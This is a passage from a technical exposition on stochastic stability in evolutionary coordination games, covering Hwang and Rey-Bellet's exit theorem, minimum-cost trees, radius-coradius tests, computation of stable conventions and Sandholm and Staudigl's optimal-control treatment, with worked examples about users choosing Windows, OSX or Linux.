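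The choice between them affects the cost of the next mistake. If the OSX user moves first, eight Windows users remain and the Windows user's switch to Linux costs 6.5. If the Windows user moves first, seven remain and the OSX user's switch costs 5.4. Both orders lead to the same state, but the second costs 1.1 less.

In general, let m be the strategy of the status quo convention, from which the population starts. Suppose that one agent leaves m and another leaves some other strategy i, and that the second of the two switches is to strategy l. Having the m-player go first saves

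(1/n) × [(A_mm − A_lm) − (A_mi − A_li)] = (1/n) × (L_im + L_ml − L_il).

Either form of the marginal bandwagon property makes this saving positive, a result Hwang and Rey-Bellet call the first comparison principle. In the example, the saving is (8 + 9 − 6)/10 = 1.1.

To apply it to a whole path, Hwang and Rey-Bellet find the last step at which someone leaves a strategy other than m. Suppose she moves from i to l, and in the next step someone moves from m to k. There are several cases.

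- If k and l both differ from i and m, the two agents can trade places in the sequence, which lowers the cost.
- If l is m, one agent returns to the status quo strategy just before another leaves it. When k is i, these steps cancel out, and both can go. Otherwise a single switch from i to k has the same effect. It costs less, because the return to m would have increased m's lead over k.
- If k is i and l is not m, the two steps together amount to one switch from m to l, which costs no more than the first step alone.

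Each of these changes either shortens the path or moves the unwanted step closer to the end. If the step reaches the end, we can replace it with an m-player's switch to l at the same cost. The path still leaves the basin of attraction, because a strategy with a higher payoff than m keeps that advantage when one more agent abandons m.

This last replacement requires that someone still plays m. By Honda's theorem, the assumption about mixed equilibria gives the game the total bandwagon property, so a strategy that nobody uses cannot be a best reply.

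In the example, moving the Windows user's switch to Linux ahead of the OSX user's reduces the total cost from 34.8 to 33.7. The OSX user's switch to Linux now comes just before a Windows user's switch to OSX. Replacing both with one switch from Windows to Linux reduces the cost by a further 4.5, to 29.2. In the new path, seven Windows users switch one at a time: two to OSX, then two to Linux, then three to OSX.

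### Grouping identical mistakes

A path on which players only switch away from the status quo strategy can still alternate between different kinds of mistakes. As noted earlier, swapping two consecutive mistakes of different kinds changes the cost by the skew divided by n. Here, putting the switch to OSX first lowers the cost by 0.6.

Because the difference is constant, a path that splits up identical mistakes can never be the only cheapest one. For example, in the sequence OSX, Linux, OSX, moving the last step to the middle gives OSX, OSX, Linux, and moving the first step there gives Linux, OSX, OSX. One of these changes lowers the cost by 0.6 and the other raises it by 0.6. If the skew had the opposite sign, the other change would lower the cost, and if it were zero, all three paths would cost the same.

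The argument also works for whole blocks. Suppose that a path contains an early block of a identical mistakes and a later block of b mistakes of the same kind, with other mistakes in between. Let D_1 be the change in cost from moving the later block forward to join the early one, and D_2 the change from moving the early block back to join the later one. Hwang and Rey-Bellet's second comparison principle states that

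a × D_1 + b × D_2 = 0.

The two changes cannot both raise the cost, so one of them yields a grouped path that is at least as cheap.

In the example, two switches to OSX precede the two switches to Linux and three follow them. Moving the three later ones ahead of the Linux switches takes each past two Linux switches, so the cost changes by 6 × (−0.6) = −3.6. Moving the two early ones behind the Linux switches changes it by 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. The weighted sum, 2 × (−3.6) + 3 × 2.4, is zero. Moving the three later switches is the better choice. The Linux switches are then unnecessary, because five consecutive switches to OSX are enough to leave the Windows convention, at a total cost of 20.

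This stage relies on payoffs being linear in the population state, but the cost comparison does not require the marginal bandwagon property. This stage eliminates most of the remaining paths. For example, forty mistakes, half to OSX and half to Linux, can occur in about 138 billion orders, but grouping them by strategy leaves only two. The remaining unknowns are how many agents switch to each strategy and which group switches first.

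### Removing the remaining mixtures

An example by Hwang and Newton (2016) shows that in a finite population, the lowest-cost path can still contain two groups of mistakes, each of a different kind. Hwang and Rey-Bellet therefore study the large-population limit. In that limit, the cost per agent of a group of identical mistakes is the share of agents who switch, multiplied by the average of the status quo strategy's payoff leads before and after the switches. For the direct escape from Windows to OSX, the cost per agent is 2.0 with ten agents and 1.67 with 100, and it approaches 1.63 as the population grows.

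Suppose that a share s of the population switches from Windows to OSX, after which a share t switches from Windows to Linux. The lead of Windows over OSX starts at 7 and falls at a rate of 15 as s rises. Its lead over Linux starts at 9 and falls at a rate of 11 as s rises and 14 as t rises. Adding up the leads along the path gives a cost per agent of

7s − 7.5s² + 9t − 11st − 7t².

The path can end when OSX catches up with Windows, which happens when 15s + 5t = 7. Along this line, switches to Linux can replace some of the switches to OSX. When t is 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the cost is 1.63, 1.98, 2.24 and 2.42. The increases get smaller, so the cost is concave in t, and a concave function on an interval is lowest at one of the ends.

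Hwang and Rey-Bellet's proof uses this curvature. Starting from a path that mixes the two mistakes, raise s by a small amount e and lower t by an amount f chosen so that OSX still ties with Windows at the end. Then make the opposite change to the original path. The terms that are linear in e and f cancel, and the two changes in cost add up to

−15e² + 22ef − 14f².

This is negative for any e and f, because 11² is less than 15 × 14. At least one of the two changes therefore lowers the cost, so the mixed path was not the cheapest. The same conclusion holds if the switches to Linux come first, with 5 in place of 11.

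The marginal bandwagon property ensures that this works in every game the theorem covers. With strategy 1 as the status quo, the three coefficients 15, 11 and 14 are L_12 + L_21, L_21 + L_13 − L_23 and L_13 + L_31. The triangle inequality L_13 < L_12 + L_23 makes the second coefficient smaller than the first, and L_21 < L_23 + L_31 makes it smaller than the third, so its square is smaller than the product of the other two.

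A path could also end at the state where all three systems tie, with about 28% of users on Windows, 34% on OSX and 37% on Linux. The line along which OSX ties with Windows runs from the edge of the simplex to this state. The curvature argument does not rule out a path that ends exactly there, because its endpoint can move along the line in only one direction.

A direct comparison rules it out. Suppose that, on such a path, 34% of users have switched to OSX and none to Linux. Windows then leads OSX by 1.87 and Linux by 5.24. Completing the path requires 37% of the population to switch to Linux, at a cost of 0.98. If people kept switching to OSX instead, another 12% would be enough, at a cost of 0.12. Hwang and Rey-Bellet use the marginal bandwagon property to show that continuing with the same strategy always requires fewer mistakes than changing to another, and that the first of those mistakes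 involves a smaller loss.

With more than three strategies, another strategy may overtake the status quo along the alternative path. The argument then repeats with that strategy, which requires even fewer mistakes. Hwang and Rey-Bellet show that no strategy can appear twice, so the procedure ends after finitely many rounds.

Only the direct paths are left. The assumption about mixed equilibria ensures that the path from i to j leaves the basin of attraction where i and j tie, as the formula for R_ij requires. Without it, a third strategy can become the best reply before that point. In an earlier example, two strategies earn −4 against each other and a third earns −1 against either. The formula gives a direct cost of 1 between the first two conventions, but the third strategy becomes the best reply once a quarter of the population has switched, at a cost of 0.75.

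### When the marginal bandwagon property fails

Repeating a single mistake need not be the cheapest escape in games without the marginal bandwagon property. The following coordination game is an example.

| Payoff of playing | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Strategy 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Strategy 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 |

Strategy 3 does almost as well as strategy 2 against people who play 2. The loss L_21 is 9, more than L_23 + L_31 = 2, so the triangle inequality fails. The direct costs of leaving convention 1 are 0.375 for strategy 2 and 0.667 for strategy 3, so the theorem's formula would give a radius of 0.375.

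Other paths out of the convention have a lower cost. When agents switch from strategy 1 to 2, they also make strategy 3 more attractive, and its payoff was closer to strategy 1's to begin with. Strategy 3 overtakes strategy 1 when 20% of the population plays 2, at a cost of 0.36. Mixing switches to 2 and 3 lowers the cost further. After about 17% of agents have switched to 2, another switch to 2 costs 0.94, but a switch to 3 costs only 0.28. If 9% of agents then switch to 3, the population leaves the basin at a total cost of 0.352, which is lower than the cost of any path that repeats one mistake.

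In other games the formula remains correct without the property. Sandholm, Tran and Arigapudi (2018), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Equations with Semilinear Costs and State Constraints*, study a class of three-strategy games that includes this one:

| Payoff of playing | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Strategy 2 | 0 | 2 | −8 |
| Strategy 3 | 0 | −7 | 1 |

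Strategies 2 and 3 earn such low payoffs against each other that the triangle inequality fails, and no equilibrium mixes all three strategies. Even so, the lowest-cost escape from convention 1 is a series of switches to strategy 2, with a total cost of R_12 = 0.9.

The lowest-cost paths from other states are different. Suppose that 70% of agents play strategy 1, 20% play 2 and 10% play 3. If 1-players start switching to 2 immediately, leaving the basin costs 0.625. If the 3-players return to strategy 1 first, it costs only 0.4. Their return costs nothing, since 1 is the best reply, and it reduces strategy 1's payoff lead over strategy 2 from 2.5 to 2, because strategy 2 earns −8 against 3-players.

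Here the first comparison principle fails, because it is better for agents to return to the status quo strategy before others leave it. Sandholm and colleagues explain that these paths turn along the edge of the simplex only because no agents playing strategy 3 remain, and would otherwise continue in the same direction. The radius is unaffected, because at the convention every agent already plays the status quo strategy and none can return to it.

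Games with a compromise strategy often lack the marginal bandwagon property, and their long-run outcomes can be quite different from those of games without one. *Transitions between equilibria in bilingual games under logit choice* (Arigapudi, 2020) starts from two-strategy coordination games in which the risk-dominant convention is inefficient but noisy best-response rules still select it. Arigapudi adds a bilingual option, which lets an agent coordinate with users of either strategy at an extra cost. If this cost is low enough, the logit rule selects the efficient convention instead.

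### Other choice rules

The proof also depends on how the probability of a mistake varies with payoffs. Under the probit rule, agents see payoffs with normally distributed shocks instead of the extreme-value shocks that lead to the logit rule. With three strategies, the cost of a mistake is then proportional to the square of the payoff loss if the third strategy pays no more than the average of the best strategy and the one adopted. If it pays more, its payoff also affects the cost, because the agent must misjudge two better strategies at once.

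These costs are not linear in the population state, so the change in cost when two mistakes are swapped varies from state to state, and the argument for grouping identical mistakes no longer holds. *Exit from equilibrium in coordination games under probit choice* (Arigapudi, 2020) returns to optimal control to find the most likely escapes in a class of three-strategy coordination games. Hwang and Rey-Bellet note that it identifies conditions under which the solution resembles the one for the logit rule. The resemblance is not guaranteed, because according to Sandholm and colleagues, the edge of the simplex can constrain the lowest-cost paths under probit choice even if the game has the marginal bandwagon property and an equilibrium that mixes all three strategies.

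More of the proof applies to better-reply rules, under which an agent compares a new strategy with her current one rather than with the best available. The cost of a switch is then the payoff she gives up relative to her current strategy, or zero if she gains. For an agent leaving the status quo strategy, that strategy is the best reply, so the cost is the same as under the logit rule. Hwang and Rey-Bellet point out that identical mistakes can therefore still be grouped together. But a Windows user and an OSX user who try Linux no longer incur the same cost, so a new argument would be needed to show that agents switch only from the status quo strategy along the lowest-cost path.

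The theorem also takes the limit as mistakes vanish before the limit as the population grows. Sandholm and colleagues conjecture that the opposite order leads to the same predictions in games with simple payoffs. *Selection problems in Large Deviations in Games under the logit choice protocol* (2020) restates the question for the logit rule as a problem about partial differential equations and answers part of it.

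## From escape costs to the stable convention

The exit theorem gives the cost of leaving each convention. The time the population spends at a convention also depends on how easily it gets there from elsewhere. Let C_ij be the transition cost, the lowest cost per agent of getting from convention i to convention j by any route, including through other conventions. A theorem about trees shows how to combine these costs into one number for each convention, and the convention with the lowest number is stochastically stable.

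### The tree theorem

A tree rooted at one convention has one arrow out of every other convention, and following the arrows from any starting point leads to the root. The tree's cost is the sum of the transition costs along its arrows. The stochastically stable conventions are the roots of the trees with the lowest cost. Freidlin and Wentzell developed this method for dynamical systems with small random disturbances, and Young brought it into game theory in *The Evolution of Conventions*.

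A tree is a set of routes to the root from everywhere else, so its cost is low if the root is easy to reach. It has no arrow out of the root, so it excludes the cost of escaping from there. A convention that is hard to leave therefore tends to have a low-cost tree, because every other convention's tree must include the cost of leaving it.

The theorem follows from an exact formula for the stationary distribution μ. Draw trees on all the population states instead of only the conventions, and let the weight of a tree be the product of the one-period probabilities of its arrows. If q(x) is the total weight of all trees rooted at x, then

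μ(x) = q(x) / Σ_y q(y).

To check this, it is enough to show that the weights q balance the flows out of and into each state:

q(x) Σ_{y≠x} P(x → y) = Σ_{y≠x} q(y) P(y → x).

Each term on the left combines a tree rooted at x with an arrow out of x. In the resulting diagram, every state has one outgoing arrow, and the only loop passes through x. Each term on the right combines a tree rooted at some y with an arrow from y to x, which produces the same kind of diagram. Every such diagram appears exactly once on each side, because removing the arrow out of x gives the tree on the left, and removing the loop's arrow into x gives the tree on the right. The two sides are therefore equal.

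When β is large, the weight of a tree is roughly exp(−β × its cost), so the minimum-cost trees outweigh all the others. As β grows, μ(x) falls exponentially at a rate equal to the difference between the lowest cost of any tree rooted at x and the lowest cost of any tree. The state x is therefore stochastically stable exactly when this difference is zero.

The remaining step is to reduce trees on thousands of states to trees on a few conventions. In games with the marginal bandwagon property, best replies lead from every state to some convention at zero cost. We can therefore extend any tree on the conventions to all the states without raising its cost, by replacing each arrow with a minimum-cost path and letting every remaining state follow best replies.

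The reverse step is less obvious, because in a tree on all the states the paths out of two conventions can merge, and the tree's total cost then includes the shared stretch only once. From the state where they merge, best replies lead at zero cost to some convention k, so the merging paths can end at k instead. If k's own path is among them, only that path continues along the shared stretch. Repeating this at every such state gives a tree on the conventions that costs no more than the original.

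In a game with a potential function, the theorem reproduces the earlier result. Under the logit rule, the cost of a step and the cost of the reverse step differ by the difference in potential between the two states, so C_ij − C_ji = f_i − f_j, where f_i is the potential per agent at convention i. A tree rooted at j contains a path from i to j. Reversing the arrows on that path gives a tree rooted at i that costs f_i − f_j less, so the convention with the highest potential has the minimum-cost tree. In the game with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 for coordinating and zero otherwise, the minimum-cost trees rooted at the three conventions cost 0.525, 1.025 and 1.525. Successive costs differ by 0.5, as do the corresponding potentials of 1.5, 1 and 0.5.

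### Direct costs in place of transition costs

The theorem requires the transition costs C_ij, but the exit theorem gives only the direct costs R_ij. Hwang and Rey-Bellet show that the direct costs are often sufficient.

Repeated switches from i to j are one way of getting from i to j, so C_ij can be at most R_ij. It may be lower if a detour is cheaper. But every route out of convention i, wherever it leads, must first leave i's basin of attraction, and the exit theorem puts the cost of that at the smallest R_ij. Hence

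min over j of C_ij = min over j of R_ij = r_i,

where r_i is the radius of convention i. If the direct path to j attains this minimum, C_ij and R_ij are equal. The direct costs thus give the exact cost of the cheapest arrow out of each convention and an upper bound on the cost of every other arrow.

A tree rooted at i has an arrow out of every other convention j, and that arrow costs at least r_j. The tree therefore costs at least the sum of all the radii minus r_i.

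In the operating systems game with benefits of 8, 7 and 6, the radii are 1.63 for Windows, 1.38 for OSX and 0.89 for Linux. Each root has three trees, and the table gives their costs when every arrow has its direct cost.

| Root | Both others go straight to the root | One goes through the other | The reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 3.03 | OSX to Linux to Windows: 2.28 | Linux to OSX to Windows: 4.02 |
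| OSX | 3.52 | Linux to Windows to OSX: 2.53 | Windows to Linux to OSX: 4.78 |
| Linux | 4.28 | Windows to OSX to Linux: 3.02 | OSX to Windows to Linux: 5.03 |

For each root, the minimum-cost tree uses only the lowest-cost arrow out of each of the other two conventions, so its cost equals the lower bound. Replacing the direct costs with the true transition costs may lower the costs of some other trees, but not below the values in the middle column. The minimum tree costs for the three roots are therefore exactly 2.28, 2.53 and 3.02, and Windows is stochastically stable.

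The cost gap between Windows and OSX is 0.25 per agent. With 100 agents and β = 1, the population is therefore roughly exp(25) times as likely to be at the Windows convention as at the OSX one, a factor of tens of billions. These costs are limits for large populations, but the margins are wide enough that the ranking also holds for 100 agents who follow the direct paths, where the same trees cost 2.33, 2.59 and 3.08 per agent.

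Risk dominance alone cannot identify the stable convention here, because the pairwise comparisons form a cycle. Deviating from Windows to OSX loses 7 and deviating from OSX to Windows loses 8, so OSX risk-dominates Windows. Linux risk-dominates OSX by 7 to 6, and Windows risk-dominates Linux by 9 to 5. Such a cycle cannot occur in a game with a potential.

Knowing which system risk-dominates which is also not enough to identify the stable convention. If the benefit of OSX rises from 7 to 7.6, each system still risk-dominates the same rival as before, and everyone is still best off at the Windows convention. But the cost of leaving OSX for Linux rises from 1.38 to 1.60, while the cost of leaving Windows for OSX falls from 1.63 to 1.57. OSX now has the largest radius and the lowest-cost tree, so it replaces Windows as the stable convention.

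### The naive minimization test

The same calculation works in any game whose lowest-cost arrows meet two conditions. Following the lowest-cost arrow out of each convention must eventually lead into a loop. If there is only one such loop, and it contains a convention with the largest radius, that convention is stochastically stable. Binmore, Samuelson and Young (2003), in *Equilibrium selection in bargaining models*, call this the naive minimization test.

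If i is the convention with the largest radius, removing the arrow out of i breaks the only loop and leaves a tree rooted at i. The cost of this tree is the sum of all the radii minus r_i. A tree rooted at any other convention k costs at least the sum of all the radii minus r_k. Since r_k is at most r_i, that tree costs at least as much as the one rooted at i.

Hwang and Rey-Bellet's result makes the test practical because we can use the direct costs to identify a lowest-cost arrow out of every convention. The test still works when arrows tie for the lowest cost, since the proof needs only one choice of lowest-cost arrows that forms a single loop.

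Choosing the lowest-cost arrow out of each convention separately usually doesn't account for whether the arrows form a tree. This can go wrong in a population with two groups of similar conventions.

| Payoff of playing | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Strategy 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Strategy 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Strategy 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

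Strategies 3 and 4 are nearly compatible, so the lowest-cost arrow out of each leads to the other, at a cost of 0.25. The lowest-cost arrows out of 1 and 2 also lead to each other, at a cost of 2.25 from 1 and 0.25 from 2. These arrows form two loops, so removing one arrow does not produce a tree. Convention 1 is still stable, because the payoff matrix is symmetric and its largest diagonal entry, 8, belongs to convention 1. A game without a potential would need a different test for stability.

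### Radius and coradius

That test compares the cost of leaving a convention with the cost of reaching it. Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability …*, introduced it as part of an argument that long-run stability is related to how quickly a population moves toward a convention and away from it. The coradius of convention i is the highest cost of reaching i from any other convention, taking the cheapest route from each:

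CR_i = max over j ≠ i of C_ji.

If r_i is greater than CR_i, convention i is the only stochastically stable one. The lowest-cost tree rooted at any other convention j becomes a tree rooted at i when we add an arrow from j to i and remove the arrow out of i. The added arrow costs at most CR_i and the removed arrow costs at least r_i, so the new tree has a lower cost. The lowest-cost tree overall must therefore be rooted at i.

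For a single convention, this is the same inequality as the local resistance test of Binmore and colleagues. Ellison's version also applies to a group of conventions, in which case the stable ones must belong to the group. Hwang and Rey-Bellet again replace the unknown transition costs with direct costs. Because C_ji is at most R_ji, it is enough that

max over j ≠ i of R_ji < min over j ≠ i of R_ij.

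In the four-strategy example, the direct cost of reaching convention 1 is 0.25 from convention 2 and 0.45 from each of the other two. Convention 1 has a radius of 2.25, well above both costs, so it easily passes the radius–coradius test.

The operating systems game does not pass the test in this form, because the radius of Windows is 1.63 and the direct cost of reaching it from OSX is 2.13. Going through Linux seems no better at first, since the two moves cost 1.38 and 0.89, or 2.28 in total.

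Ellison's modified coradius subtracts the radii of the intermediate conventions from the total cost of each route. On the route from OSX through Linux to Windows, subtracting Linux's radius of 0.89 reduces the cost from 2.28 to 1.38. The cost of reaching Windows from Linux is 0.89. The modified coradius of Windows is therefore at most 1.38, which is less than its radius of 1.63, so Windows passes the test.

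The subtraction is justified because a tree rooted at OSX already contains an arrow out of Linux, which costs at least 0.89. Adding arrows from OSX to Linux and from Linux to Windows, and removing the original arrows out of Linux and Windows, turns it into a tree rooted at Windows. The added arrows cost 2.28 and the removed ones cost at least 0.89 + 1.63 = 2.53, so the new tree has a lower total cost. The same replacement works for a route with any number of intermediate conventions.

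This reflects Ellison's point that change is faster when it can proceed through a series of small steps. In the operating systems game, the population can settle at Linux after the first series of mistakes and stay there until the second, so the mistakes between OSX and Windows do not all have to happen in one run.

Direct costs also allow a broader check, which compares bounds on the true tree cost of each root. The minimum-cost tree under direct costs gives an upper bound, and the radii give a lower bound. If the upper bound for one root is below the lower bounds for all the others, its convention is stable. In the four-strategy example, the upper bound for convention 1 is 0.95 and the lower bound for each of its rivals is 2.75. Some games pass none of these checks and require the transition costs themselves.

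### What happens to risk dominance

Under uniform mistakes, the local resistance test leads to a result of Kandori and Rob. If one strategy risk-dominates every other in a game with the marginal bandwagon property, more than half the population must err to upset its convention, but fewer than half must err to reach it from any other convention. The convention's radius therefore exceeds its coradius, so it is stable.

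Hwang and Rey-Bellet point out that stable conventions under the logit rule need not satisfy this criterion. The size of the losses now matters too, so 1/2 no longer separates the radius from the coradius. The following losses satisfy all the assumptions of the exit theorem.

| Escape | Loss L_ij | Share who must switch | Direct cost R_ij |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 5 | 55.6% | 1.39 |
| 1 to 3 | 8 | 53.3% | 2.13 |
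| 2 to 1 | 4 | 44.4% | 0.89 |
| 2 to 3 | 4 | 36.4% | 0.73 |
| 3 to 1 | 7 | 46.7% | 1.63 |
| 3 to 2 | 7 | 63.6% | 2.23 |

Strategy 1 risk-dominates both others, but convention 3 is stochastically stable under the logit rule. The lowest-cost transitions out of each convention run from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1, with escape costs of 1.39, 0.73 and 1.63. Because these transitions form a single loop, the convention with the largest radius is stable. Leaving convention 3 for convention 1 takes fewer mistakes than leaving convention 1 for convention 2, but the first agent to err gives up a payoff of 7 instead of 5.

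A strategy that risk-dominates all its rivals is still stable if the game has a potential, since comparing potentials then amounts to comparing losses.

### Computing the answer

When the shortcuts fail, a computer can find the minimum-cost trees once the transition costs are known. Listing every tree quickly becomes impractical, because s strategies give s^(s−2) trees for each root, which is 3 for three strategies, 125 for five and 100 million for ten.

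The Chu–Liu/Edmonds algorithm avoids the list. For a given root, it draws the cheapest arrow out of every other convention. If the arrows form no loop, they are the cheapest tree. If they do, the algorithm merges the conventions in the loop into one and subtracts from the cost of each arrow leaving the loop the cost of the arrow it would replace. It then repeats the procedure on the smaller problem. A simple version takes on the order of s³ operations for each root, so even a game with dozens of strategies poses no difficulty. (Computer scientists call such a tree a minimum arborescence, and usually draw the arrows away from the root.)

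Finding the transition costs is harder. Sandholm and Staudigl describe the search for minimum-cost paths as computationally intensive unless the population is small. For a given population size, it is a standard shortest-path problem in which the points are population states, the links are possible switches, and the length of each link is its cost. Since no cost is negative, Dijkstra's algorithm can find the minimum-cost paths from one convention to all the others, and running it once from each convention gives every transition cost.

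A game with n agents and s strategies has (n + s − 1)!/(n!(s − 1)!) states, and this number limits the size of the games this approach can handle.

| Strategies | States with 100 agents | Possible switches |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,151 | 30,300 |
| 5 | 4,598,126 | 88,425,500 |
| 10 | about 4.3 trillion | about 350 trillion |

Searching the whole grid is easy on a laptop with three strategies and feasible with five if the program is efficient, but it is infeasible with ten. The exit theorem is most useful for games that large, because its formula for the radii involves only pairs of strategies and does not require the grid.

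Unlike the formula, the grid search gives the exact costs for a finite population and does not require the marginal bandwagon property. Without that property, play might settle in other states or groups of states, so the program should first check for these using the costless switches and include any it finds in the trees. But each search gives the answer for only one payoff matrix and one population size, whereas the formula shows how the answer depends on the payoffs.

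Another approach is to compute the stationary distribution at a high β and see where its weight lies, but this runs into rounding errors. At the Windows convention, the probability that a reviser tries OSX at β = 6 is about exp(−42), or 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. Standard double-precision arithmetic rounds 1 minus this number to 1, so a program that stores the probability of staying put will treat the convention as impossible to leave. If this happens at several conventions, the stationary distribution is no longer unique, and the computed answer may be meaningless.

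The Grassmann–Taksar–Heyman algorithm, a version of Gaussian elimination, reduces the problem. It uses only the probabilities of moving between different states and never subtracts, so small probabilities keep their accuracy. The open-source Python library QuantEcon.py implements it. At still higher β, some stationary probabilities become too small for the computer to represent, so the program has to store their logarithms. In the limit, multiplying probabilities becomes adding costs and adding probabilities becomes taking the lowest cost, so the calculation again involves finding shortest paths and trees.

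In *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions with Applications to Multiagent Learning in Repeated Games*, Wicks and Greenwald (2005) present an exact algorithm for finding the limiting distribution of a Markov chain as the noise vanishes. The user therefore does not have to guess how small the noise must be.

Simulation programs such as ABED, by Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, let users watch finite populations revise their strategies, but they are less useful for identifying the stable convention when mistakes are rare. In the operating systems game with 100 agents and β = 1, even an escape from Linux, the easiest convention to leave, takes on the order of exp(89) revisions. Simulations can compare conventions only in smaller populations or at lower values of β, where escapes happen often enough to count.

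## Getting from one given convention to another

A convention can have the largest radius and still not be stable, as in this game:

| Payoff of playing | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Strategy 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Strategy 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Strategies 1 and 2 are partly compatible, so a population can easily move between their conventions. Conventions 1, 2 and 3 have radii of 0.67, 0.17 and 1.14. Convention 3 has the largest radius but lies outside the loop formed by the lowest-cost arrows, and we can't tell from any of the tests based on radii which convention is stable. Because the matrix is symmetric, we can use the potential to show that convention 1 is stable. Convention 3 is hard to leave but even harder to reach, with direct costs of 1.64 from convention 1 and 1.25 from convention 2.

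In a game without a potential, we would need the transition costs themselves. These are harder to find than radii, because a path to a given convention can cross the basins of other conventions.

### From single switches to a continuous path

Sandholm and Staudigl simplify the search by letting the population size n grow. Each switch changes the state by 1/n, and they let each revision take 1/n units of time. As n increases, the steps shrink and a path through the grid of states increasingly resembles a continuous curve x(t) in the simplex. Let u_j(t) be the rate at which the share of agents on strategy j changes.

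At each moment, some strategies are gaining agents. Multiply the rate at which each of them gains agents by the payoff that a new adopter gives up relative to the best reply, and add up the results. The cost of the path is the total of these amounts over time:

c = ∫₀ᵀ Σ_j [u_j]₊ × (max_l π(l, x) − π(j, x)) dt,

where [u_j]₊ equals u_j if it is positive and zero otherwise. Only gains count, because under the logit rule the cost of a switch does not depend on the strategy that the agent leaves. The speed of travel makes no difference either. Moving twice as fast doubles the integrand and halves the time.

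Suppose agents switch directly from Windows to Linux at rate 1 in the game with benefits of 8, 7 and 6. An agent who switches at time t gives up a payoff of 9 − 14t, which reaches zero at t = 9/14. The integral of this loss from t = 0 to t = 9/14 is the area of a triangle, 2.89, as before.

A continuous path can also do something that no finite population can. It can send agents from Windows to OSX and to Linux at the same time and at equal rates. Real agents have to alternate, so the direction of each step keeps jumping back and forth however large n is. Sandholm and Staudigl prove that the costs converge all the same. Over a block of about √n steps, the state barely moves, so payoffs hardly change, while the switches in the block average out to the right direction. Their convergence theorem states that

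lim (1/n) × (lowest cost with n agents) = lowest cost of a continuous path.

Connecting the states of a minimum-cost discrete path with straight lines gives a continuous path of almost the same cost per agent, so the continuous minimum cannot be higher than the limit of the discrete minimums. Approximating a minimum-cost continuous path with a sequence of single switches shows that the continuous minimum cannot be lower than that limit. The proof assumes that minimum-cost paths do not become arbitrarily convoluted as n grows. The theorem also requires the cost of a mistake to vary continuously with payoffs, which excludes uniform mistakes.

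### A condition that the cheapest path must meet

There are still infinitely many curves to compare. Optimal control theory avoids this by using a function V(x), the lowest cost of getting from state x to the basin of the target convention. V is zero in that basin, and its value at the starting convention is the transition cost.

Consider a small move away from x in any direction. The cost of the move plus the resulting change in V cannot be negative, or the move would lead to the target for less than V(x), which is supposed to be the minimum. For the best move, the sum is exactly zero. In symbols,

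min over u of [ℓ(x, u) + DV(x)u] = 0,

where ℓ(x, u) is the integrand of the path cost and DV(x)u is the rate at which V changes when the state moves in direction u. This is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. Because ℓ is piecewise linear in u, it is enough to check moves in which agents switch from one strategy to one other. With three strategies there are only six of these.

The equation quickly shows that the direct route from Windows to Linux is not the cheapest. If it were the best way to continue from every state near the Windows convention, the remaining cost there would be

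V(x) = (payoff lead of Windows over Linux)² / 28.

At the Windows convention, the lead is 9. Switching agents to OSX costs 7 per unit of population and reduces the lead by 11, so V falls by 2 × 9 × 11/28 = 7.07. The sum is 7 − 7.07 = −0.07, which violates the equation. A few switches to OSX at the start reduce the cost of the later switches to Linux by more than their own cost.

Sandholm and Staudigl turn this check into a comparison of two mixed strategies. Near the border of the target basin, repeated switches from i to k satisfy the equation if the equilibrium mixture of i and k earns at least as much against the current population as the interior equilibrium mixture. Against a population of Windows users, the mixture of Windows and Linux earns 2.21 and the mixture of all three systems earns 2.24, so the direct route fails.

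Finding a function that passes such checks would be of little use if some other path could still be cheaper. A verification theorem rules this out. Suppose we guess a continuous function V that is smooth except along a finite number of lines (or, with more strategies, surfaces of lower dimension than the simplex). If V is zero at the target, can be attained from every state by an actual path, and satisfies the equation wherever it is smooth, then it is the true minimum cost. The three conditions are

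- V(x) = 0 for every x in the target set,
- V(x) = ∫ ℓ dt along some path from x to the target, for every x,
- min over u of [ℓ(x, u) + DV(x)u] = 0 wherever V is smooth.

Along any path, the equation implies that ℓ is at least −dV/dt. Integrating from start to finish gives a cost of at least V(start) − V(end), which equals V(start) because V is zero at the target. The proof is harder for paths that run along a line where V has a kink and no derivative. Boltyanskii, and later Piccoli and Sussmann, handled these by approximating them with paths that meet such lines only finitely many times.

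### Three strategies

Sandholm and Staudigl solve the problem for three-strategy coordination games that have the marginal bandwagon property and an equilibrium that mixes all three strategies. The solution depends on the skew, which measures how far a game is from having a potential.

With zero skew, the lowest-cost transition from convention i to convention j is always the direct one along the edge, so C_ij = R_ij. This cost equals the drop in potential from i to the mixed equilibrium of i and j.

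From other states, many paths may tie for the lowest cost, because the order in which agents abandon the best reply does not affect the total cost. Sandholm and Staudigl's earlier working paper, *Large Deviations and Stochastic Stability in the Small Noise Double Limit, II* (2014), also shows that such ties can occur throughout an area of states only in games with a potential. If two directions are optimal throughout an area, they determine the derivative of V there, and a function with that derivative exists only if the payoffs satisfy the symmetry condition for a potential.

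Even so, the potential has to be used with some care. Suppose that a game pays 3, 2 and 1 for coordinating on strategies 1, 2 and 3, and that 90% of agents play strategy 1 and 10% play strategy 2. The drop in potential from this state to the mixed equilibrium of 1 and 3 is 0.85. But the lowest-cost path into the basin of convention 3 has a cost of 0.91, and it ends at a different state, where the 10% still play strategy 2. Reaching the mixed equilibrium would require them to switch too. Because strategy 2 is not a best reply, their switches would cost more than the resulting drop in potential.

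With non-zero skew, label the strategies so that the cheaper of the two round trips runs from i to j to k and back to i. Transitions in this direction are still direct, so C_ij = R_ij. For a transition in the opposite direction, there are two candidates:

C_ik = min{R_ik, R_ij + ½ × x*_k × D_k}.

Here x*_k is the share of agents on strategy k in the interior equilibrium, and D_k is how far k's payoff falls below that of the other two strategies at the mixed equilibrium of i and j.

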